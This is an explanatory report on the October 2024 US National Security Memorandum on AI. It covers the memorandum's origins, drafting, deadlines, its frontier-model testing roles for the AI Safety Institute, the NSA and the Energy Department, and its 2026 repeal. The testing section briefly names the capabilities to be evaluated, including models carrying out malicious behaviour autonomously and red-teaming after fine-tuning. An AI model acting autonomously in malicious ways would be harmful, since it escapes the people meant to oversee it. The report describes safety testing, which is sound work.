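# The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence, from the 2023 Order to Its Repeal

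## What the memorandum was

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. It told American agencies who should test the most powerful commercial models for dangerous abilities, how to keep the American AI industry ahead and protect its secrets from foreign actors, and how soldiers and intelligence officers should adopt AI. The White House published a companion document the same day, the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security" (the framework), which set rules for what agencies may and may not do with AI. President Donald Trump left the memorandum in force for more than sixteen months of his second term, then rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026.

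Biden had committed to the memorandum a year earlier, in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. An earlier presidential directive had also addressed AI and national security. The White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trump's executive order of 11 February 2019, cites a national security memorandum of the same date on protecting the American advantage in AI "and Related Critical Technologies". Biden's memorandum dealt only with AI but covered a much wider range of issues. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes it as by far the most comprehensive statement yet of American national security policy on AI.

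### What a directive of this kind can do

Presidents run the executive branch partly through written directives, of which executive orders are the best known. The Constitution does not mention this power, but officials and courts have accepted since George Washington's time that a president needs it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), a separate line of national security directives developed after the Second World War, and each president tends to rename it. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump signed National Security Presidential Memoranda. Biden called his National Security Memoranda. Presidents keep many of these documents secret for years or decades, but Biden published most of this one.

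Calling the document a memorandum rather than an executive order makes no legal difference. In January 2000 the White House counsel asked the Justice Department whether a presidential directive has less legal force than an executive order. Randolph Moss, then the acting head of the office that advises the executive branch on law, answered that it does not. His opinion, *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), rests on the principle that legal effect depends on the substance of a president's decision rather than the form of the document. He cited a 1945 opinion that had treated a letter from President Roosevelt as a directive with the force of law. Moss added that, unless its text provides otherwise, a directive remains in force after its author leaves office until a president acts on it.

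Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25, so nearly all the work with deadlines fell to officials who answered to his successor. Only two of the deadlines in the public text fell within those 88 days, one for a working group on how to buy AI (30 days) and one for a coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers (45 days). The 90-day tasks came due on 22 January 2025, two days into Trump's term. The longest single deadline, for guidance on computer-based research in biology and chemistry, ran to April 2026.

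The memorandum was binding within the executive branch, but only the president could enforce it. Biden's main means of enforcement was to require the heads of seven bodies, including the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, to send him a detailed account of what they had done within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. Section 8 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies to carry out the memorandum within existing law and with whatever money Congress had appropriated, and it gave nobody a right to enforce the memorandum in court. Trump attached nearly the same clauses to his 2019 order and to the 2026 memorandum that replaced Biden's.

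The memorandum had limited power over spending. Biden told the White House chief of staff to "coordinate" efforts to speed up permits for building data centres and power plants. CSIS read that verb as an admission that Congress and state and local governments held much of the authority over budgets and regulation.

The memorandum imposed no duties on companies. Biden addressed it to federal officials, and its passages on testing companies' models repeatedly use the word "voluntary". In the 2023 order, by contrast, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of certain powerful models report to the government on their training runs, security and safety tests (White House, 2023). On a White House press call the evening before the memorandum's release, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. A senior official replied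 that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about commitments the government could make itself. The memorandum could still affect companies indirectly, for instance when the committee that reviews foreign investments asked whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to AI training techniques.

A president can withdraw a directive signed by an earlier president unless Congress has written its substance into statute. Trump did this in June 2026 with one sentence in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

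### Three objectives and the sections that serve them

Section 1 makes the case for acting, and section 2 lists three objectives. Sections 3, 4 and 5 each take up one of them.

Section 3, the longest at about eight of the 21 pages in the official text, serves the objective that the United States lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". It covers the supply of skilled people and computing power, the protection of American AI from foreign intelligence services, and the testing of frontier models. Biden assigned much of the testing to the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department. Safety testing is part of the leadership objective rather than a separate one, and the memorandum justifies it partly by saying that good tests would help preserve American leadership.

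The government was also to use powerful AI for national security, "with appropriate safeguards". Section 4 covers this in about seven pages. Half of it is about getting AI into agencies faster through hiring, purchasing and clearer internal policy, and the other half, where Biden called for the framework, is about controlling the risks.

The remaining objective was a stable international system for governing AI, built with allies and grounded in law and human rights. Section 5 covers this in little more than a page and sets only one deadline, giving the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms. Section 6 sets up the reporting and the coordination group, section 7 gives definitions, and section 8 states the legal limits.

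Accounts of the memorandum differ on its three objectives. In the signed text, the third objective is international, and the safeguards on the government's own use of AI belong to the second. CSIS gives the third as governance within the national security agencies, with the international work as one part of it. On the press call, one official included international governance in the objective of leading and listed a principle about American values last.

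### Institutions and terms

The National Security Council is where the president and senior officials settle security and foreign policy. Its staff works for the White House. Its Deputies Committee, a standing group of the departments' second-ranking officials, was responsible for approving the framework. The national security adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs, is the president's senior aide in this field. Jake Sullivan held the post in October 2024. Most of the reports Biden ordered were to go to the adviser, or to the president through the adviser.

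The Intelligence Community consists of 18 American intelligence organisations, which the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. They include the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps secure government networks, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images.

NIST's *national security system* glossary entry gives the definition in federal law, which covers government information systems that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for code-making and code-breaking related to national security, for commanding military forces, as an integral part of a weapon, or in some other way critical to a military or intelligence mission. The definition excludes routine payroll and finance systems, even at the Pentagon. National security systems have long had their own rules,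 and in the 2023 order Biden exempted AI in them from the guidelines he was requiring for testing other AI, leaving a gap for the memorandum and the framework to fill. The separate treatment has outlasted both documents. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), Trump set out cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that match or exceed those for other federal systems.

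The same concept determined which agencies had to follow the rules on government use. A "covered agency" was any member of the Intelligence Community, plus any other agency when it used AI as part of a national security system. The Treasury, for example, was covered when it used AI as part of such a system, but not when it used a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions. The definition excluded the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff.

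The memorandum uses the 2023 order's very broad definition of AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. It defines a frontier AI model much more narrowly, as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. That definition has no fixed threshold, so a model that qualified in October 2024 would stop qualifying once newer models far outperformed it. The 2023 order's term, "dual-use foundation model", instead required at least tens of billions of parameters and a high level of performance, actual or easily added, at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order also set an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training for its reporting rule. The memorandum uses both terms, "frontier"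 mostly for the models to be tested and "dual-use foundation model" for the guidance to developers.

Model weights are the numbers inside a model that determine what it produces from a given input. Developers set them through training, which takes an enormous amount of computing power for a frontier model. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without repeating that work, which makes them the obvious target for theft. The memorandum introduced a broader category, "critical technical artifacts", for information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating or using a model if someone other than its developer had it. The category includes weights and, in some cases, training data and code. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight models.

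The memorandum also distinguished AI safety from AI security. "AI safety" covers harm that AI may do to people and society, whether through misuse, accident or unintended behaviour. "AI security" covers the protection of AI systems from attack, theft and damage.

### Why frontier models, when the framework covers all AI

Most AI in military and intelligence use before 2022 was specialised, such as systems for recognising faces or voices. As CSIS observed, the memorandum mostly leaves these tools aside and concentrates on the general-purpose models that came to prominence with ChatGPT. On the press call, an official explained this focus by saying that the abilities of large language models were about to shape geopolitical, military and intelligence competition. Section 1 adds two practical reasons. Private companies had built these models with computing power and expertise that the government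 largely lacked, so agencies could not carry on as before. One general model might also replace many single-purpose tools, which calls for shared purchasing, infrastructure and rules across agencies.

The framework applies to every kind of AI, probably because it governs how AI is used, and the harm from a bad use does not depend on how new the model is. An old face-recognition program can put the wrong person under surveillance as easily as a new one. The two documents overlap somewhat, though, because the part of the memorandum's section 4 that calls for the framework also covers AI in general, and lists risks such as discrimination, privacy harms and overreliance on automated outputs.

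There was also an administrative reason for having two documents. According to CSIS, the framework was easier to amend because the Deputies Committee could approve it and review it periodically, whereas the president himself had signed the memorandum.

### The classified annex

The memorandum has a classified annex that, according to the public text, covers "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. An official on the White House call said that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats" and did not elaborate. Maher Bitar, a senior member of the National Security Council staff, had said in June 2024 that part of the memorandum would stay classified.

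Biden required agencies to report on their "taskings" in all sections of the memorandum, including the classified annex, so the annex evidently contained orders as well as analysis. Nobody outside the government can check whether agencies carried out those orders, and any judgement of the memorandum's effects has to allow for that. When Trump replaced the memorandum, he called for a new classified annex within 90 days.

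### Chronology

- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs the 2023 order, which requires the memorandum.
- **24 October 2024.** Biden signs the memorandum, and the White House publishes it with the framework.
- **20 January 2025.** Trump takes office and revokes the 2023 order. The memorandum remains in force, although it still relies on the revoked order for many of its definitions.
- **5 June 2026.** Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces the memorandum.
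- **December 2026.** NSPM-11 governs AI in national security agencies. Towards AI developers, federal policy still relies largely on voluntary testing and partnerships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which also notes an apparent shift of emphasis from AI safety to AI security.

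## How the 2023 order required the memorandum and how it was drafted

Biden required the memorandum in section 4.8 of the 2023 order, the last section in the part on safety and security. The section has an introduction and two clauses. Its stated purpose, in the text the White House issued, was a "coordinated executive branch approach to managing AI's security risks".

### What Biden asked for

Biden put his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, in charge of the memorandum. They were to oversee an "interagency process", in which departments negotiate a common text instead of receiving one from the White House. The 2023 order also made Reed chair of a new White House AI Council, with members from almost every department. Biden gave no reason for pairing the two men, but the council was coordinating the rest of the order, so Reed's involvement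 probably helped to keep the military and intelligence rules in line with the civilian ones.

They had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write a proposed memorandum and submit it to the president. Biden set no deadline for signing it.

The memorandum had to address AI in national security systems and any other AI that the government used "for military and intelligence purposes". This broader wording let the drafters go beyond national security systems, and the final rules apply to the intelligence agencies' use of AI on any kind of system. The drafters also had to take account of existing efforts to govern such AI, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's binding policy on autonomy in weapons.

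Clause (a) called for guidance to the Defense Department, the Intelligence Community and other agencies on the "continued adoption" of AI, which presupposed that they were already adopting it and should continue. The guidance had to set specific practices for checking AI systems and managing their risks when their use might affect the rights or safety of "United States persons", a legal term that mainly means citizens and permanent residents. The order extended this protection to other people only "in appropriate contexts", which it did not define.

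Clause (b) required the memorandum to direct further action against the use of AI by foreign governments and other foreign actors in ways that threatened the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, or the security of the United States and its allies.

The memorandum that Biden signed a year later covered much more than section 4.8 required. That section did not call for a policy on skilled immigration, faster permits for data centres, or a central role for the Commerce Department in testing companies' models, yet these subjects fill much of the memorandum's longest section. The response to clause (b) is harder to trace, because Biden dealt with adversaries' use of AI mainly in the classified annex. The public text has much more on stopping foreign states from stealing American AI.

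### The gap in the civilian rules

Section 4.8 was needed partly because of an exemption elsewhere in the order. In section 10.1 Biden gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 150 days to write rules for the government's use of AI. Each agency was to appoint a chief AI officer, and the large ones were also to set up boards of senior officials to oversee it. For uses that affect people's rights or safety, OMB was to set minimum practices, such as checking data quality, looking for discrimination, telling people when an agency is using AI, and offering human review of decisions that go against them. OMB issued the rules as Memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, exactly 150 days after the order.

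The last paragraph of section 10.1 exempted AI used as a component of a national security system and left it to "the proposed National Security Memorandum". For the 210 days between M-24-10 and the signing of the memorandum, agencies still had to obey existing law and their own internal policies, but no government-wide counterpart to M-24-10 applied to these systems.

Civil-liberties groups raised concerns about the memorandum in a July 2024 letter to Sullivan and Reed. Twelve organisations signed it, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, along with three individual experts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2024), also a signatory, announced the letter on 23 July, three days before the drafters' deadline. In the full text, published by the Brennan Center (2024), the groups asked the White House to use M-24-10 as the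 baseline. They pointed out that agencies use some AI systems for both law enforcement and national security, for example to monitor ports of entry, and that the same commercial products are used across the government. If the rules for national security systems were very different from those for other systems, an agency might escape the stricter set by classing a system as national security.

The groups also wanted:

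- public disclosure of which systems the memorandum covered and how agencies were using AI in them;
- regular reports to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog;
- strict time limits on any waiver of the safeguards;
- bans or heavy restrictions on a long list of uses, including mass surveillance, predictive policing, emotion recognition and the selection of targets for attack.

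Their main demand on oversight was that no agency should be the only judge of its own compliance.

They got much of the first request. Biden directed that the framework serve as the national security counterpart to M-24-10 and be "as consistent as possible" with it, to the extent feasible and appropriate. The memorandum gave them less of what they wanted on outside oversight. As the White House published it, it required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year and send the updates to agency heads and the national security adviser, but not to Congress or the public.

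The letter probably did not cause even the first result. Conrad Stosz, then OMB's director of AI, had told the trade publication MeriTalk (2024) in February that the memorandum would "direct risk management practices" for national security uses affecting Americans' rights and safety. Section 4.8 had already required it to do so. The groups were pressing the drafters to make these practices strict, but the drafters had nearly finished by the time the groups wrote.

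### The drafting

The best evidence about the drafting comes from a few officials' public statements at the time. In March 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, described the work to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. He said the aim was to let the military and intelligence agencies use AI in a way that served American interests and lived up to American values, and to counter adversaries' use of AI. These aims were close to the two clauses of section 4.8.

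By June, officials were describing a broader memorandum. Maher Bitar, the National Security Council's coordinator for intelligence and defence policy, and Tarun Chhabra, its senior director for technology and national security, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations on 24 June. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New AI Nat'l Security Memo Coming This Summer, US Officials Say*, Bitar said that American AI companies were "a significant target" for foreign adversaries and that the drafters planned to address this in the memorandum. Chhabra said that officials were already discussing security with the leading laboratories, and that both sides broadly agreed they had to do more. He gave no clear answer when asked whether the government was considering export controls on AI models themselves.

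The public record shows that companies were consulted, more than that they lobbied. Buchanan said in March that he valued their detailed knowledge of how fast the technology was moving, and that officials were also talking to academics and civil society. In September 2024, Sullivan, the White House chief of staff and the president's chief economic adviser met the heads of AI companies, chip makers, data-centre builders and electric utilities to find out what was holding up construction. Buchanan later said that they had called the meeting before the memorandum came out "because we knew it was coming". A month after the meeting, Biden signed the memorandum, which required the chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centres and power supplies. The sequence suggests that officials were starting early on a task the drafters had already planned, but it doesn't show that the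 companies had asked for the provision.

At the June event Bitar also said that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once". CSIS took the likely audiences to be federal agencies, American AI companies, allies, and rivals such as China and Russia. The memorandum gave allies a broader justification for the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China that the Biden administration had imposed in October 2022. The administration had publicly justified them by citing the Chinese military's use of AI, which some allies found too narrow a reason for reversing 25 years of trade policy. The memorandum treated the most advanced general-purpose models as strategically important in themselves. Its public text never names China, although officials did so freely on the White House press call.

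Officials told CSIS that they had drawn direct inspiration from early American strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, a 1950 report that urged President Truman to greatly expand nuclear and conventional forces in response to the Soviet Union. The comparison is loose, as CSIS acknowledged, because Biden's memorandum calls for no such expansion. But the comparison shows how important the drafters thought AI was.

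Buchanan was more modest afterwards. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview on 9 December, he declined to put the memorandum in the same category as those papers, but said that AI was on a par with the technologies they dealt with. He added that the Defense Department, with some help from the intelligence agencies, had paid for the early development of nuclear weapons, rockets, radar, microprocessors and the internet, so officials understood these technologies and could steer them. Private companies, however, had paid for frontier AI, and the government had "very little control" over what they released. NSC-68 could recommend what the government should build, but Buchanan and his colleagues had to work out how the government could test, buy and protect what companies were building, which helps to explain why so much of the memorandum is about relations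 with companies.

The interviewer, Gregory Allen, mentioned an expert who thought the 2023 order and the memorandum read as if different administrations had written them. Buchanan answered that the same people had written both and that he considered them consistent.

On the press call before the memorandum's release, a senior official said that a "lawyers group" was working "very intensively" in parallel with the policy process to make sure that agencies complied with existing law and to deal with new legal questions as they came up. The official spoke in the present tense, so the group apparently expected to continue its work after the release.

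### Delivered in July, signed in October

Buchanan said in March that the memorandum was due at the end of July, "so you can hold us to that deadline". Bitar was a little more careful in June. He said the drafters were "driving very hard" to finish on time and expected to succeed, but that it was "a complex task". He also said that publication would come "soon", and that the lawyers had cleared officials to say "this summer".

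On 26 July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) stated that agencies had completed all of the order's 270-day tasks on schedule. MeriTalk reported that the National Security Council had delivered the memorandum to the president by the deadline. Biden signed it on 24 October, 90 days after the deadline and 12 days before the presidential election.

Sullivan and Reed had to submit a proposal within 270 days, and according to MeriTalk they did. In that sense, Buchanan was right when he said in December that the administration had met all of the order's deadlines, including the one for the memorandum. But Bitar had led people to expect a published document in the summer, and by that standard the memorandum was late. Buchanan did not explain in December what had happened in the three months between delivery and signature, and neither did the officials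 on the press call, who spoke only of a policy process lasting "the last year or so".

Every deadline in the memorandum ran from the day of signing, so the delay postponed them all. If Biden had signed on 26 July, nine more tasks would have fallen due before he left office, including those for the National Security Agency and the Energy Department to develop ways of testing models for cyber and nuclear dangers. The large group of 180-day tasks would still have fallen due two days after his term ended.

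In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal the 2023 order. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) suggested that repeal would be much harder for Trump if agencies had already finished most of the work. They had, but Trump still revoked the order on his first day in office. The memorandum survived because it was by then a separate directive.

### When the work fell due

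The public text contains 30 tasks with a deadline counted from the date of signing. The table gives the calendar dates.

| Days | Date due | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Coordination group of chief AI officers |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | Review of intelligence priorities; meeting on visa processing; committee on AI talent |
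| 120 | 21 February 2025 | Ability to test models for cyber and nuclear risks; plans for staff training; strategy on international norms |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | Cybersecurity rules for AI in national security systems; study of joint development with allies |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | Ten tasks, including tests of at least two frontier models, guidance for developers, and departments' own rules on AI |
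| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Plan for classified chemical and biological tests; advice on purchasing rules |
| 240 | 21 June 2025 | Use of AI and powerful computers to improve biosafety |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | First reports to the president, including those on model testing; pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 365 | 24 October 2025 | First joint report of the coordination group |
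| 540 | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

According to CSIS, the framework also gave agencies 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to put its safeguards for high-impact uses into practice.

Trump's officials inherited 28 of the 30 tasks. The first of these was due two days after he took office, and a third of all the tasks came due together three months later.

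The last of the memorandum's first deadlines passed 49 days before Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026. The repeal cut short the reporting that Biden had wanted to continue for at least five years. The departments' second annual reports to the president were due in July 2026, and the coordination group's second report was due that October.

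## Who was to test frontier models, and for what

Section 3.3 of the memorandum set out how agencies would test whether a company's new model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Biden divided the work by subject and by whether it was classified, because the AI Safety Institute had technical staff and contacts with developers, but other agencies held much of the secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that some of the tests needed.

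| Who | What to test for | Kind of test | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons; ability to act autonomously | Unclassified | 22 April 2025 |
| National Security Agency | Help with cyberattacks | Classified | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological dangers | Classified and unclassified | 21 February 2025 |
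| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute | Biological and chemical dangers | Classified | 22 May 2025 (plan only) |

### The institute's tasks

In the text the White House published, the institute is the government's "primary" point of contact for developers who volunteer their models for testing before or after release. The Commerce Department, acting through the institute, was also to build an "enduring capability" to lead unclassified testing before release. Where appropriate, these tests were to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression as well as the dangers in the table.

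Caleb Withers drew attention to the memorandum's word "enduring" in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He noted that many tasks in the 2023 order were one-off reports, whereas this one was meant to last. He expected developers to train models with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by 2030, so a single round of tests would soon be out of date.

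The institute's first dated task was to "pursue voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their developers released them. It was to assess whether the models could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

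The institute could add risks to the list. It was to tell the developer and the national security adviser what it found, along with any fixes the developer should make before release.

This was a modest target. In August 2024 the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. One model from each company would be enough. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, called the deadline feasible for this reason in Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift*. But he questioned how it fitted with another task due the same day, issuing guidance for developers on how to test models.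 The institute would be testing models while still writing that guidance. It could build on its first guidance on dual-use models, published that summer, as MeriTalk noted.

The new guidance was to explain how to measure whether a model could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or automated cyberattacks. It was also to cover wider social harms, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. Developers would get advice on preventing misuse, checking whether their safeguards worked, and managing risk from before development through to release. The guidance was voluntary for companies, but federal agencies that released their own dual-use models trained substantially on biological or chemical data had to apply the institute's guidance on those subjects "as appropriate and feasible".

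The institute also had 180 days to develop or recommend benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, in science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. A model that reasons and programs better may also be more useful to an attacker, though none of these skills is dangerous in itself. Withers welcomed the task. He thought that the main weakness of frontier models in 2024 was losing track of a goal during long pieces of work, and that progress on this could transform hacking, weapons experiments and military research.

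The institute's first yearly report to the president was due within 270 days. It had to summarise the findings of the institute's own tests and any that others had shared, state whether the models had needed fixes and whether the fixes had worked, and judge whether the testing methods were good enough. The science of testing was young, so the president would need that judgement to know how far to trust a passing result. Biden asked the Energy Department for a similar judgement on its tests of models for nuclear risks.

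### The classified tests

Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires someone who knows the right answers, many of which are secret. Withers gave another reason for classified tests, which is that unclassified ones may underestimate what a hostile state could do with the same model. Specialised data can make a model much better at a particular task, and governments hold much of the data that matters for weapons and espionage.

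The NSA, working through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' capacity to detect, generate or worsen cyber threats. The tests were to measure how far a misused model could speed up an attack. The institute was also testing for cyber dangers, so the two bodies had to coordinate.

The Energy Department does its nuclear work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. The department also had 120 days, but the memorandum required it only to "seek to develop" its tests, a looser instruction than the NSA's. The tests were also to cover radiological dangers, such as bombs that scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

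Biden described the nuclear testing in more detail than any other kind. The department was to build and maintain facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, using secret information about nuclear weapons. It would write automated tests, keep them up to date, and build an interface for red-teaming, in which people try by hand to get dangerous output from a model. It also had to work out the legal and technical means of moving models into these facilities quickly and securely. This was probably among the hardest of its tasks, because a company's unreleased model is one of its most valuable secrets.

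By 22 April 2025 the department was to use these facilities to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at a suitable level of classification. It had to test the model largely as the developer had supplied it and, where appropriate, again after fine-tuning (extra training on a chosen set of examples) or other changes that might improve its performance. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so testing only the original version could miss much of the danger.

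For biological and chemical weapons, Biden asked for a plan before any classified tests. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write it, in consultation with the Pentagon and others. The plan had to set priorities for the tests, protect classified information, and ensure that other countries would not mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". To outsiders, a government laboratory measuring how well an AI system can help design a pathogen could look much like one designing pathogens.

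Homeland Security was to advise on whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results. The Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run the tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) also lists tasks unrelated to testing companies' models. For example, agencies were to develop better ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and the National Science Foundation was to bring universities and scientific publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing computational models of biology.

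### Who would hear about the results

With so many testers, the institute could easily have missed other agencies' findings. Biden ordered every agency that conducted or funded AI safety tests to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. The Energy Department had 30 days to test a model and another 30 to share the results. A developer that kept to its own schedule could release the model before the institute had seen the department's nuclear results.

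If any agency found that a dual-use foundation model could be used to significantly harm public safety, the institute was to be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending what to do. The company would deal mostly with an office it already knew. But some of the most serious findings would come from classified tests, and the institute could not share secret details with company staff without security clearances.

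Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, thought the institute was the natural body for this work but doubted it could cope. He counted eight tasks due in the following year for which it was fully or partly responsible. He found the split between the institute and expert agencies such as the NSA unclear, and thought the institute would need skill in dealing with other bureaucracies as well as technical talent. It also lacked "significant funding and staff", and the memorandum provided no new money.

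### The limits on testing

The two-model target was "subject to private sector cooperation". The institute was told only to "pursue" testing, so it could have met the requirement by asking, even if every developer had refused. Ben Buchanan told CSIS in December 2024 that companies worked with the institute on a "100 percent voluntary basis" under a memorandum of understanding. The government could test open-weight models without the developer's help, but only after release.

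No finding under section 3.3 could block a release. The institute could recommend a fix, but the developer could decline it. The memorandum provides no further step, even when an agency has concluded that a model could seriously endanger the public. "There's no binding anything from the AI Safety Institute," Buchanan said. Biden also did not require the institute to publish its results, though publication might have put public pressure on a reluctant company.

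The institute also had no say over whether a model was suitable for the government's national security work. Section 3.3(d) leaves that decision to the agency that wants to use the model, under the rules in the framework. The separation makes some sense, because a model can be harmless in public use and still too unreliable for an intelligence analyst. But officials did not always explain it clearly. On a White House press call before the memorandum's release, a reporter asked about using error-prone commercial AI in national security settings. One official replied partly by citing the institute's work and the Energy Department's classified tests, although the institute's tests were not meant to settle that question.

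Shea-Blymyer thought companies might be similarly confused. If an agency stopped using a company's product, he warned, the company might complain to the institute because it was the company's main contact in government. He advised the institute to make clear which tests it was responsible for and which were the responsibility of the agencies buying AI.

### A charter without a statute

In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), an official said that the memorandum "serves as a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute". The description makes sense because Congress had never passed a law to establish the institute, which the Commerce Department had announced on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the 2023 order. The memorandum, signed by the president, gave it a defined role. The president could also tell the NSA to share its test results, which a small office in a standards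 agency had no power to do. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) also emphasised the institute's new links with the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Energy Department.

A statute would have made the institute much more secure, because Congress could have made it permanent and authorised its budget. Its charter came instead from a memorandum, which Trump could revoke on his own, as he did in June 2026. Even before then, the Commerce Department could reorganise the institute or change its priorities, and in June 2025 the department renamed it.

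Paul Winfree, director of budget policy in Trump's first White House, thought the lack of a statute made the institute illegitimate. In National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (October 2024), he objected that the institute had taken $10 million from a fund meant for upgrading government technology. His complaint about Congress's role has some force, but the word "regulatory" in the title does not fit an office that could not order companies to do anything.

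In October 2024 more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities asked Congress to formalise the institute in law by the end of the year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition of Over 60 Companies, Non-Profits Call on Congress to Formalize AISI*. Their letter, organised by ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), argued that legislation and accompanying funding would give "much needed certainty" to the government's work on AI safety. Center for AI Policy's *It's time for Congress to support the AI Safety Institute* made the same case and described the institute as "hindered by limited resources" despite its new duties.

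Members of both parties tried to pass a bill before Trump took office, and some hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, as NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, killed the Senate version, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). The House Science Committee revived the idea on 25 June 2026, less than three weeks after Trump rescinded the memorandum. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the institute's successor into law.

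### Whether testing should be voluntary

Congress had passed no law requiring developers to submit their models for testing, so Biden could offer tests far more easily than he could demand them. His officials also argued that a voluntary system was better. Buchanan mainly argued that companies would benefit. Staff at AI companies had told him that they knew a lot about AI but much less about, for example, how it might be misused in biology, a subject on which the government had decades of experience. He also argued that safety standards could speed up a technology. Early railways had many accidents, he said, until companies and the government agreed on standards, after which trains became safer and faster.

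A service that companies want to use is also easier to defend politically. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, praised NIST's AI work because it "provides services for all entities of government" and might deliver them efficiently.

Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan for CSIS, compared the institute to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose safety tests he described as voluntary but something every customer would want. The comparison leaves out that the agency publishes its crash-test ratings, sets binding safety standards for cars, and can order recalls.

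The Brookings commentary offers a closer precedent from NIST itself. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily sent NIST their facial-recognition programs, and NIST has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Because NIST publishes the rankings, buyers can compare programs, which gives developers a financial reason to improve them. The memorandum required the institute to report its findings to developers and officials but let it decide whether to publish them, as it did with its first evaluations.

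The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, welcomed the AI Safety Institute's new role but wanted the government to go further. In the *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the group's policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry called it "vital" to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements.

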